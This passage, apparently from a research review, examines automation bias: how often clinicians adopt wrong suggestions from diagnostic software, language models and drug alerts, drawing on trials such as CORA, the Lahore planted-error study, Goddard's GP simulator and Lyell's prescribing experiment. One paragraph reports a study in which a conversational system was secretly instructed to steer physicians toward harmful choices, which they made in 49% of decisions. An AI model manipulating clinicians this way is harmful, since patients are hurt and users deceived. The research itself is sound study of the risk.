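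The evidence against the drug was much stronger in the second experiment. A typical physician saw about 34 treated and 26 untreated patients, and in groups of that size a useless drug would rarely look even 25 points effective. Physicians rated it at 68 for the "high sensitivity" class and 47 for the other. Some may have misunderstood the scale and reported the percentage of treated patients who recovered, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. That percentage was 70, and the ratings for the "high sensitivity" class were close to it in both experiments. This would not explain why the rating for the other class was 20 points lower.

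The difference between the two classes is good evidence that the labels mattered, since nothing else separated the patients. But neither experiment had a group without labels, so the experiments cannot show how much of the general overrating of the useless drug came from the AI. People often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, and physicians might have done so without any labels.

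It is also unclear whether it mattered that the labels came from a computer. In 2025, Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among ordinary internet users in a version of the experiment that did not explicitly describe the classification as AI. In the first experiment with physicians, those who considered the AI reliable did not follow its labels significantly more than those who doubted it. The physicians may have believed what the experimenters told them about the patients, as they might have believed a laboratory report.

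### From the written case to the clinic

Wrong advice is far more common in these experiments than it should be in a clinic. The AI list lacked the right diagnosis in half of Harada's cases, half of Jabbour's AI-assisted cases used a biased model, and every participant in Vinas's experiment got useless labels. As in Novotny's electrocardiogram experiment, so many bad suggestions may have made the clinicians suspicious, which would reduce the effect.

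The same high error rate greatly exaggerates the total harm. In Jabbour's trial, the two models together lowered accuracy by about four percentage points when clinicians saw ratings without heatmaps, because each model supplied half of the cases. If a bias affected only one patient in twenty, and the other results stayed the same, average accuracy would rise by about two points. It would fall only if the bias affected more than about one patient in five. Even if average accuracy rose, the bias would still harm the patients it affected, which would be especially troubling if they all belonged to one group, such as the very old.

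Written cases also remove most of the usual ways to check a diagnosis, such as examining the patient again, repeating a blood test or asking a colleague. In the Swedish study of false atrial fibrillation, a cardiologist corrected the diagnosis every time a physician asked. The lack of these checks inflates the effect of wrong advice, most of all in Vinas's experiments, where the label was the only information about the patient. However, written cases also make errors easier to catch, which shrinks the effect, because they put the important findings on one page. On a ward, the fact that contradicts the software may be in an old letter that nobody opens.

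Simulations are closer to clinical practice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians reviewed data for six simulated intensive care patients with sepsis and examined a mannequin. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse asked them what to prescribe for the next hour.

Because a wrong answer in a survey harms nobody, some participants probably make less effort than they would for a real patient and accept the suggestion more readily, which would inflate the effect. But they also know that researchers will score their answers and may suspect a trick, which could reduce it. Responsibility for a real patient could also increase or reduce the effect. It gives doctors a reason to check the software, but also a reason to follow it, since they would have to explain why they ignored correct advice.

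The choice of cases probably inflates the effect too. Researchers tend to pick difficult cases, as Friedman did, and doctors who are unsure of their own diagnosis have more reason to defer. Many patients in ordinary practice have a fairly obvious diagnosis, so a wrong suggestion should be easier to reject.

Experiments also usually stop at the first answer. In practice, patients come back, further results arrive and other doctors take over, as happened with some of the Swedish patients, and each of these can lead to a corrected diagnosis. Vignettes therefore overstate how many wrong diagnoses will last. However, a doctor who withholds treatment because of a wrong diagnosis may never see the outcome that would reveal the mistake.

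Without a control group, counting every agreement with wrong advice overstates its effect, as Harada's figures of 56% and 16 points show. A before-and-after comparison may understate the effect if clinicians stick to their first answers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes findings from simulated reading experiments, and from trials without the necessary comparison, as "signals" that suggest hypotheses for further testing. That seems right for estimates of how large the effect is in practice. The evidence that wrong advice can change a clinician's answer is stronger, since Harada's randomised comparison and Jabbour's much larger trial both found that effect.

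## Do clinicians catch the errors of large language models?

Large language models write paragraphs, whereas electrocardiogram machines print short labels and the systems in Harada's and Jabbour's experiments produced lists and scores. A model can name a diagnosis, give the findings for and against it and propose the next tests, as a specialist's letter might. According to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, two-thirds of American physicians use such models in clinical practice, and one in five consult them for second opinions.

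### How the advice differs from older software

Older decision support usually runs automatically, interpreting every ECG and running the same checks on every order. With a chatbot, the clinician decides whether to ask and what to tell it. This could limit the harm, since a doctor who is sure of the diagnosis may not ask and so never see the wrong advice. But doctors probably ask most often when they are unsure, which is also when they are least able to spot a mistake.

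The errors of language models are also harder to anticipate. Software with fixed rules tends to repeat the same kinds of error, such as mistaking extra beats for atrial fibrillation or warning about a drug the patient has stopped taking, and users can learn to look for them. A language model may answer a question correctly but get it wrong when someone rewords it, or it may support its answer with a test result that does not exist.

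A language model's answer can depend on what the doctor already believes. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases with an AI system. When the system had seen the physician's three diagnoses, its answer included all three in 48% of cases. When it answered first, the two lists shared all three diagnoses in only 3%. The analysis was exploratory and covered 58 exchanges, but the gap suggests that the system was often repeating the physician's ideas. A doctor who enters a wrong diagnosis may therefore mistake the system's repetition of it for independent confirmation.

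PPC Land also reports that 76.6% of the severely harmful mistakes in the Stanford study were omissions, in which the model left out an important test or treatment. A drug checker that misses an interaction shows no alert, but a language model that leaves out a blood test still gives the doctor a plan that looks complete and sensible, so the doctor may be less likely to ask what is missing. The experiments described below mostly concern wrong diagnoses, so they provide little evidence about omissions.

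### Does fluent prose make wrong advice more convincing?

Many writers suspect that fluent writing makes a language model's errors harder for clinicians to catch, because confident, well-organised language can make a weak answer look reliable. Sánchez calls the concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. A direct test would give doctors the same wrong diagnosis either as a bare label or as a polished explanation, and compare how often they accepted each.

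Some findings come close to showing that polished writing itself makes doctors less sceptical. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors were willing to act on fabricated research summaries. This would be evidence of an effect of polish only if doctors were more sceptical of the same claims in plainer wording. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians deferred especially strongly when they read such an explanation before forming their own view. But doctors may have responded to the reasons in the explanations rather than to the fluent writing.

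References to medical literature may matter more than style. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answer to sources. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, 46 dermatology physicians gave an answer, saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

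Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. Those 23 negative consultations are only 3% of the 736 answers, but the physicians started out right while CORA was wrong in just 48 cases, and in 17 of those they switched to a wrong answer. That is 35% of the cases in which wrong advice could have misled them. (The other six losses apparently occurred when CORA was right, a reminder that people sometimes talk themselves out of a correct answer.)

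Much depended on whether the physician thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer.

| | Source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: ended up right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: stayed right | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking the sources was sensible, because CORA was right about 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question saw support in its sources, and 66% of the time when they did not. But in the few cases where a source appeared to support a wrong answer, checking it misled the physicians.

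The second row of the table covers only 48 answers, and the study did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have rated its sources more generously, so their change of mind may have partly caused the rating rather than resulted from it. The questions that received wrong answers with plausible sources may also have been harder. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show physicians the same wrong answer with and without its citations.

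Chanda and colleagues argue that their physicians did not show automation bias, because they resisted wrong advice about two-thirds of the time. That is a very demanding standard for automation bias. A doctor who gives up a right answer for the computer's wrong one in a third of cases is still adopting the computer's errors.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

CORA's errors were not deliberate, but Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Lahore planted errors for a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. They first released the study as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* and published it in NEJM AI in 2026. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

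In a trial registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences as *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary references. Half of the physicians had access to unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The registry entry describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

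In an example from Bihorac, a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable condition in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation named amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and cited an electromyogram (a test of the muscles' electrical activity) that was not in the case. A physician could have discovered this by rereading the case.

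The plan that Akhtar and colleagues (2025) registered as *Trust or Verify?* scored physicians on their reasoning as well as their final answer. Physicians listed three possible diagnoses and earned one point for each plausible one. Their accounts of the findings for and against each diagnosis earned one point if partly correct and two if fully correct. They then chose a top diagnosis, for one point if it was reasonable or two if it was the best answer, and proposed up to three next steps, again for one or two points each. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

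| | Accurate advice throughout | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The trial was small, with 22 physicians in each group, but chance is unlikely to explain the loss in reasoning score. The 95% confidence interval for the loss was 8.3 to 19.7 points.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three had altered recommendations. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians with flawed advice averaged about 62% on the altered cases, on both measures. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of these physicians never saw the errors. The effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was therefore probably even larger.

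But the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without advice, so it cannot show how much of the gap was due to harm from the errors. Part of the gap may be help that the group given wrong advice missed out on. In Tsai's electrocardiogram experiment, harm accounted for less than half of the equivalent gap. The share due to harm may be greater in Lahore, since the researchers chose errors that doctors ought to recognise.

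The result shows that 20 hours of instruction, including practice in evaluating a model's answers, did not make physicians immune to its errors. Although the result is often taken as a verdict on training, it cannot show whether the course helped, as Bihorac points out, because everyone took it. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, does not settle the question, because all of them had training too. A later trial from Lahore, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a prompt for physicians to scrutinise the model's advice, but they had also been trained. To find out whether the course helps, a trial would need to randomly assign physicians to take it before or after the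 test.

The errors came from the researchers, so a better model would not have changed the outcome. In practice, a better model would make such errors rarer, but perhaps also leave doctors less prepared for them.

### Agreement with advice the doctor never saw

The physicians in Lahore read a finished case, but in a real consultation the doctor gathers the facts by asking questions, and an early wrong idea can determine which questions come next. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that listens to the conversation and displays possible diagnoses, further questions and suggested examinations while the doctor is still talking. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

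Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose voices and answers came from a language model. The cases were deliberately difficult. The researchers randomized whether the physician could see the assistant's suggestions, but the assistant produced them either way. They could therefore measure how often doctors reach the assistant's wrong answer on their own, a measure the Lahore trial lacked.

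The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. Physicians' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they could not. Some of that agreement is to be expected, because the assistant received only the physician's questions and the patient's replies, so a physician who pursued the wrong disease also steered the assistant towards it.

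Over-reliance, measured as the difference between the two groups, was 17 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +36.8). This difference could be due to chance, and the study had too few wrong suggestions to tell. But it is close to the 16 points in Harada's experiment, which used a different kind of software, written cases and another measure of agreement. Together, the two results make a moderate effect more believable than either would alone.

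The assistant also helped physicians, who included the right diagnosis among their three answers in 75% of consultations with visible suggestions and 65% without. The comparison physicians had no references of any kind, which exaggerates the assistant's benefit. The benefit came from the harder cases. In the easiest quarter, physicians did about eight percentage points worse with the assistant. This may not mean that it distracted them from diagnoses they would have made unaided, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined an easy case as one that unassisted physicians got right. Some of those correct diagnoses must have been lucky, and almost any comparison group would look worse on those cases.

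### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

Doctors also defer to human specialists, who also make mistakes. If doctors accept a chatbot's advice no more readily than a colleague's, they may miss its errors because of ordinary trust in expert opinion rather than a particular trust in computers.

In a randomised study of internal medicine faculty (senior physicians who also teach), participants rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, according to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report from October. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate, whichever source they believed the advice came from.

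Equal acceptance under either label counts against two popular assumptions, that doctors dismiss advice once they know a machine wrote it, and that they find it more authoritative for the same reason. It does not show whether the physicians were right to accept the advice. If the advice was good, adopting it was the right decision under either label, and the result would not show how well these physicians catch errors.

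Doctors may still be wrong to defer to a language model as they would to a colleague, because the model fails in unfamiliar ways. A doctor who calls a cardiologist can ask a follow-up question, knows roughly what cardiologists get wrong, and can expect the cardiologist not to invent a test result.

A more extreme case is a model instructed to mislead its users. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians a conversational system to use on cases in their own field, the intensive care of brain injury and disease. When the researchers secretly instructed the system to steer physicians towards harmful choices, they made harmful choices at 49% of the decision points, compared with 2% when it steered them towards correct choices. Only two physicians reported suspecting manipulation.

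### When the notes look the same

One large trial in ordinary outpatient care found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot's conclusions. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot for about three and a half minutes before their appointment. The chatbot wrote a report with their history, up to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests, and the specialist read it for about 15 seconds. The other patients' reports gave only their age and sex. The average consultation was 29% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot on their own, at 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4.

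To look for automation bias, the researchers trained a program to distinguish specialists' notes on patients who had used the chatbot from notes on patients who had not. They had 576 notes of the first kind and 300 of the second, and used two-thirds for training and the rest for testing. The program's F1 score, which combines the share of chatbot notes it found with the share of its picks that were correct, was 0.57. Tossing a coin would score about the same with this mix of notes. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments also did not differ significantly between the two groups. Tao and colleagues regard this as compelling evidence that the specialists were not simply adopting the chatbot's output.

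The test could detect wholesale copying or a general change in how specialists write, but it was badly suited to detecting occasional copying of a wrong diagnosis. Suppose that the chatbot named the wrong disease for 10% of patients and that specialists accepted half of those errors. About 29 of the 576 notes would then contain a mistake that came from the chatbot, and only about ten of those would be in the set used for testing. They would look normal, because a note that wrongly records gastritis reads just like one that rightly records it, and many patients in the comparison group have gastritis too. The program was given only the notes, without the chatbot's report or the patient's true diagnosis, so it could not recognise the error. Counting diagnoses does not help, because replacing a right one with a wrong one leaves the total unchanged.

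The trial's design also made copied text unlikely. The researchers had specialists read the report on the patient's phone to prevent them from pasting it into the notes. A specialist could still remember a diagnosis of two or three words and type it in.

Other results suggest that the reports did influence some specialists. Of the 72 who found the chatbot useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features. The diagnoses in the notes agreed with the chatbot's for 66.7% of patients, and most of the remaining notes had an empty diagnosis section. Where the experts could compare the two, agreement was above 90%. Agreement could be that high because the chatbot was accurate, even if every specialist ignored it, or because specialists often followed a less accurate chatbot.

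The trial could have separated these possibilities by borrowing from the Madrid simulation. If the comparison patients had also talked to the chatbot, but their specialists had not seen the reports, the researchers would know how often specialists agree with the chatbot on their own. Independent experts could then have identified the chatbot's errors and checked whether they appeared more often in the notes of specialists who had read the reports.

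## What do prescribers do when drug alerts are wrong or missing?

The experiments on diagnosis mostly measured commission errors, because the software nearly always gave the clinician an answer to accept or reject. Drug alerts let researchers study omission errors as well. Two experiments tested people using prescribing software with deliberate errors. Goddard gave general practitioners advice on which drug to choose. Lyell and colleagues gave medical students alerts about drugs they had just ordered, and sometimes withheld an alert that should have appeared.

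### General practitioners and wrong advice

Goddard's participants were 26 general practitioners (GPs) in the UK's National Health Service. Each read 20 short cases online, typed a prescription for each one and rated their confidence in it. They could assume the diagnoses were correct. After each answer, the simulator showed a recommended prescription and let the GP change theirs. The advice was right in 14 cases and wrong in six, which were selected at random for each GP. An information page had warned the GPs that some answers might be incorrect.

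In one case, a 23-year-old man had banged his elbow six weeks earlier. The elbow was now red, swollen and tender, he had a mild fever, and fluid from the bursa (the cushioning sac over the joint) was full of white blood cells. These are signs of infection, so the right prescription was the antibiotic flucloxacillin with a painkiller. Anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen or naproxen were wrong answers because they would ease the pain but leave the infection untreated. A GP who first typed flucloxacillin and then replaced it with ibuprofen made a negative consultation.

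| Before advice | After advice | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 190 (36.5%) |
| Wrong | Right | 68 (13.1%) |
| Right | Wrong | 27 (5.2%) |
| Right | Right | 235 (45.2%) |

In Goddard's study, GPs' accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3% after they saw a simulator's advice, but 15 of the 26 changed at least one right answer to a wrong one. These negative consultations made up 5.2% of all answers (27 of 520). Goddard puts the rate at 17.3%, counting only the 156 answers for which the simulator gave wrong advice.

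Even that figure understates the effect, because the GPs were right only about half the time before seeing any advice. They probably began with a right answer in about 79 of the 156 cases. On that estimate, wrong advice led them to abandon about a third of their initial right answers. The dermatology physicians who used CORA abandoned almost the same share, 35%.

By the same reasoning, the GPs probably began with a wrong answer in about 180 of the 364 cases where the advice was right, and they corrected 68 of them (38%). They were therefore nearly as willing to give up a right answer for bad advice as a wrong answer for good advice. Goddard's own test supports this. Of the 95 changes that made an answer right or wrong, 28% were for the worse. Since 30% of the advice was wrong, that is about what one would expect if the GPs could not tell good advice from bad. With only 95 changes, the test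 could have missed a modest ability to tell them apart. Still, most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from the simulator being right more often than the GPs, and little from the GPs choosing well when to follow it.

None of the GPs said they always followed the advice, and most noticed that some of it was dubious. Four called the simulator unreliable, but each of them still changed between two and four answers, and two made negative consultations, changing right answers to wrong ones. In the pilot study, one tester followed wrong advice to switch a patient with depression from fluoxetine to duloxetine, and described "a very real sense of falling for the automation bias".

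The GPs had fewer ways to check the advice than they would have in a surgery. The simulator had no drug reference, and Goddard removed the case once the advice appeared so that a second reading would not improve the answers. This also prevented GPs who doubted the advice from rechecking the patient's symptoms.

Marking the answers was also difficult because doctors can reasonably disagree about the best drug. Three outside experts who marked a sample of answers agreed 85% of the time, so a few of the 27 changes may have replaced one defensible prescription with another.

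The sample was also small. Goddard had hoped for 72 participants, but when a mailing company emailed 3,005 GPs, 119 opened the message and 23 clicked through to the study. Goddard had to drop a planned test of time pressure. Goddard also suggests that the volunteers may have been more interested in technology than most GPs.

### False alerts and missing alerts

Goddard's simulator always gave a recommendation, so the experiment could not test what happens when a warning fails to appear. Lyell and colleagues designed their experiment to measure the errors that follow both wrong and missing alerts. They recruited 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees, who would soon be prescribing as junior doctors.

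Each student completed nine scenarios on a simulated electronic prescribing system. Each scenario gave a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, much like the task of a junior doctor admitting a patient to hospital. Only one medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal in one scenario, serious in five and significant in three.

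In three of the scenarios, the software correctly warned about the dangerous drug. In another three, it missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alert about a safe one. In the remaining three, it checked nothing, and the students knew this. The scenarios were randomly assigned to these three conditions for each student.

In a short scenario with faulty software, a student orders three medicines, called A, B and C here. Only A is dangerous. The student reads the history and enters the order for A. No alert appears, so the order stands. When the student enters B, an alert opens with a general warning about the type of problem, followed by the details. The student must either remove B or override the alert and give a reason. The alert links to the entry for B in the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard drug reference, and the entry contradicts the warning. C goes through without an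 alert.

The correct response is to prescribe drugs B and C but not A. A student who relies on the software prescribes A and C instead, so the patient receives a dangerous drug (A) and goes without a necessary one (B).

The students could have avoided this. They could open the handbook from the order form, the medication chart or the alert, so they could check A as easily as B. A video had shown them how, and the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check and believe the handbook if the two disagreed.

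But the same instructions described the alerts as "highly accurate", and the video showed one working properly, although the software was wrong in half of the scenarios that used it. The students therefore got both a warning about the alerts and a reason to trust them, as new doctors on a ward probably do.

| | No support | Correct alerts | Faulty software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drug prescribed (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
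| Safe drug dropped (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students prescribed the dangerous drug in about half of the scenarios when they had no decision support, and in one in twelve when an alert correctly warned them.

Students made more errors with faulty software than with no software. Omission errors rose by 28.7 percentage points and commission errors by 56.9. Omission errors were more common in total, but students would have made well over half of them without any software. They rarely dropped a safe drug without an alert, so the false alert caused almost nine in ten of the commission errors.

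Missing and false alerts misled similar shares of the students who would otherwise have prescribed correctly. Without support, students avoided the dangerous drug 50.9% of the time, and a missing alert lowered that rate by 28.7 points, or 56%. They kept the safe drug 92.6% of the time without support, and a false alert lowered that rate by 56.9 points, or 61%.

These losses are much larger than the third that Goddard's GPs lost. The GPs were qualified doctors and, unlike the students, had answered before seeing the advice.

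### Interruptions and longer lists

Hospital wards are noisy and busy, and prescribers might rely on software more when distracted. In some scenarios, Lyell and colleagues interrupted students who were looking at drug information. Before continuing, the students had to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose.

The interruption made no measurable difference. With faulty software, students prescribed the dangerous drug in 79.3% of interrupted scenarios and 79.2% of comparable uninterrupted ones. They dropped the safe drug less often when interrupted (59.5% against 69.2%), but this could be due to chance. The half-finished order stayed on the screen during the interruption, which made it easy to resume. A doctor called away to another patient may be gone for an hour or return to a blank screen.

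Longer scenarios made no measurable difference to automation bias either. The short ones had three medicines and three other facts about the patient, such as an allergy or a test result, while the long ones had eight medicines and nine other facts. With faulty software, students prescribed the dangerous drug in 75% of the long scenarios, slightly less often than in the short ones. This was a weak test, though, because the long scenarios were barely harder. Without support, students missed the danger in 48.3% of the long scenarios and 45.8% of the short ones.

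### Did the students stop checking?

The system logged every handbook entry that a student opened. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used these logs in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* to examine how often students checked the dangerous drug and whether checking helped. They left out the interrupted scenarios, so the totals differ slightly from those above.

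| | No support | Correct alerts | Faulty software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student looked up the dangerous drug | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Prescribed it after looking it up | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Prescribed it without looking it up | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |

The alerts largely determined which drugs the students checked. They looked up the dangerous drug in 44% of scenarios when it had an alert, and the safe drug in 49% when it had a false alert. Both figures are close to the 47% rate at which they looked up the dangerous drug without any software. When the software was running but raised no alert about the dangerous drug, they looked it up only 15% of the time. The students seem to have taken the lack of an alert to mean that the order had already been checked.

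They also spent less time reading the handbook when they had decision support. In scenarios where they opened it, reading took up 34% of their time without support, 27% with faulty software and 18% with correct alerts. The 18% figure is no cause for concern, since a correct alert shows which drug to read about and why.

A rough calculation shows that less looking up cannot explain all of the extra errors. In these scenarios, faulty software raised the share of students who prescribed the dangerous drug from 47% to 77%. If its only effect had been to stop some students from looking the drug up, and they had then done as well as students who never looked it up in the first place, the share would have risen only to about 54%. The students who stopped looking may have been the ones who most needed the handbook, but even if all of them had prescribed the dangerous drug, the share would have reached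 only about 68%.

Something else must account for the remaining nine or ten points, and possibly for much more. Students can also catch an error without the handbook, by noticing from the patient's history that a drug is unsuitable. Among students who did not look the drug up, 42.5% avoided the error when there was no software, but only 17.2% when faulty software was running. Students using the software may have thought less about each order as well as looking up fewer drugs, or the false alert may have drawn their attention to the wrong medicine.

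Lyell and colleagues think reduced checking very likely caused errors. This is plausible, but the students chose for themselves whether to check. Thirty-four opened the handbook in every scenario, and 11 never opened it. Conscientious students may look up more drugs and also read the patient's history more carefully, so some of the benefit credited to the handbook may come from the careful reading. Researchers could separate the two effects by having the system automatically open the relevant handbook entry for a random half of the orders.

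### Errors after looking at the right page

When the software was faulty, 17 of the 37 orders that students placed after looking at the dangerous drug's entry were still wrong. Researchers studying automation in other fields have found the same thing and call it "looking but not seeing". One explanation is that people who trust a system open the information that would contradict it without thinking much about what they read.

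The dangerous drug doesn't really need that explanation. More than a third of students who looked it up without any software also prescribed it, and they had no alerts to trust. The difference between 35% and 46% could easily be chance, because the 46% comes from 37 cases. A handbook entry lists many conditions and interactions, and some students probably read the right page without connecting the relevant line to the patient's history.

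Students looked up a safe drug in 111 cases after a false alert about it, and in 51 of those cases they dropped the drug anyway. The alert showed exactly what problem to look for. Students who rejected the alert often said they had looked for the problem and not found it. One wrote, "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information".

Confirming that a warning is absent from a page is harder than finding one that is there. Students who were unsure may have thought it safer to leave the drug out, especially in a simulation, where no patient would suffer without it. On a ward, they could have phoned a pharmacist. Still, students who looked the drug up made far fewer mistakes than those who didn't, who left it out 96 times out of 116.

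### Were they overloaded?

A separate analysis of the experiment, published in 2018, tested whether students relied on the software because the task was too demanding. If so, those who made errors should have reported a higher cognitive load, the mental effort that a task takes, than those who didn't. According to Lyell and colleagues, students who prescribed the dangerous drug reported a lower load than those who avoided it. Load did not differ between students who dropped the safe drug and those who kept it.

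The result counts against overload as the cause of the omission errors and fits the idea that students left the checking to the software. It does not prove that low effort caused the errors, because the load could have been lower partly as a result of missing them. A student who spots a dangerous drug has to stop, think about it and perhaps read the handbook, while one who notices nothing carries on to the next order.

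The result also does not rule out overload on a ward. The students had no time limit and no other patients to think about, so few of them may have been overloaded. Lyell and colleagues also found that students spent a smaller share of their time on the handbook in the long scenarios, which suggests that they were already cutting back on checks when they had more orders to write.

### How far the results apply to practising doctors

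The students were 24 years old on average, only seven had any training in electronic prescribing, and more than half rated their knowledge of medicines as fair or worse. Experienced doctors would recognise more of the dangerous drugs without help. But using software that is usually right could also make doctors rely on it more, so it isn't obvious that they would do better than the students when an alert is missing.

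The design of the scenarios may have exaggerated the omission errors. Every list contained exactly one dangerous drug, which an attentive student could have worked out after a few scenarios. When the software was faulty, the false alert then seemed to identify that drug, which gave the student a reason to stop looking. On a ward, a missing alert often comes with no other alert. In the experiment it always came with a false one, so the data cannot show how many students would have overlooked the danger had there been no alert. Scenarios with only one of the two faults would have answered this.

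Other features probably had the opposite effect. Dangerous orders were far more common than in practice, which may have made the students more cautious. The researchers had also just reminded the students to double-check everything, a reminder doctors don't get before each prescription.

In 2019, Lyell and colleagues called for others to repeat the work with experienced clinicians. A brief search for replications published from 2020 to 2026 found none. Lyell presented a later simulation in 2023, but it was about AI help in reading chest X-rays. Goddard's study of 26 volunteers therefore remains the main experimental evidence on practising prescribers, and it did not test whether they would notice a missing alert.

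## Why do clinicians override most alerts?

Clinicians at work override most alerts, whether true or false, although Lyell's students followed nearly two-thirds of the false alerts they saw. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled studies of drug interaction alerts in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and found an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. For drug alerts of all kinds, *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives a range of 46% to 96%.

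A few alerts can account for a large share of overrides. According to *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, one institution's software interrupted clinicians 3.7 million times in the first half of 2023, with alerts about drugs and other matters. Just 11 of the roughly 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians overrode those 11 about 95% of the time and the others about 75% of the time.

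The students may have followed the alerts partly because half of the ones they saw were correct. In practice the share is often much lower, though it ranged from 8% to 83% in the studies that AHRQ reviewed.

### Ten thousand orders

The first section's example of imperfect software shows how a share as low as 8% can arise. Suppose the example is scaled up ten times, so that 100 of 10,000 orders are dangerous. The software is right 90% of the time on both dangerous and safe orders.

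| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe orders | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts are true (8%), and only 10 of the 8,920 orders without an alert are dangerous (0.1%). A prescriber who used this software for a few months would learn both to dismiss its alerts and to trust orders without one, even though the first habit looks sceptical and the second credulous. On average, a prescriber has to check 12 alerts to find one dangerous order, compared with 892 orders without an alert.

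The alerts are still useful, because an order with an alert is eight times as likely to be dangerous as the average order. A prescriber who dismissed every alert would let through the 90 dangerous orders that the software flagged, in addition to the 10 it missed.

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, calls responding to a warning "compliance" and taking no precautions in its absence "reliance". Clinicians make commission errors when they follow false alerts (misplaced compliance) and omission errors when they miss a problem because the system failed to alert them (misplaced reliance). In Lyell's experiment, the same group of students made both kinds of error.

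That doesn't show that compliance can collapse while reliance stays high. In laboratory experiments in the 2000s, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that the two are only partly separate. An automated aid that missed problems mainly reduced reliance, but one that raised false alarms reduced both. Some prescribers may therefore respond to bad alerts by giving up on the software altogether. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) called the alerts ineffective and added, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

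### How many overrides are mistakes?

In the example, a prescriber with perfect judgement would override all 990 false alerts, which is 92% of the total, so even an 80% override rate would be too low. Researchers therefore ask reviewers to decide from the patient's record whether each override was appropriate.

The share of overrides that are inappropriate varies enormously between studies. O'Sullivan and colleagues found studies in which it was 3.2% and others in which it was more than 90%. Much depends on the kind of alert. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a team led by Karen Nanji found that clinicians at one large teaching hospital overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of the overrides in the study were appropriate, but for alerts suggesting a different drug because of the patient's kidney function, only 2.2% were.

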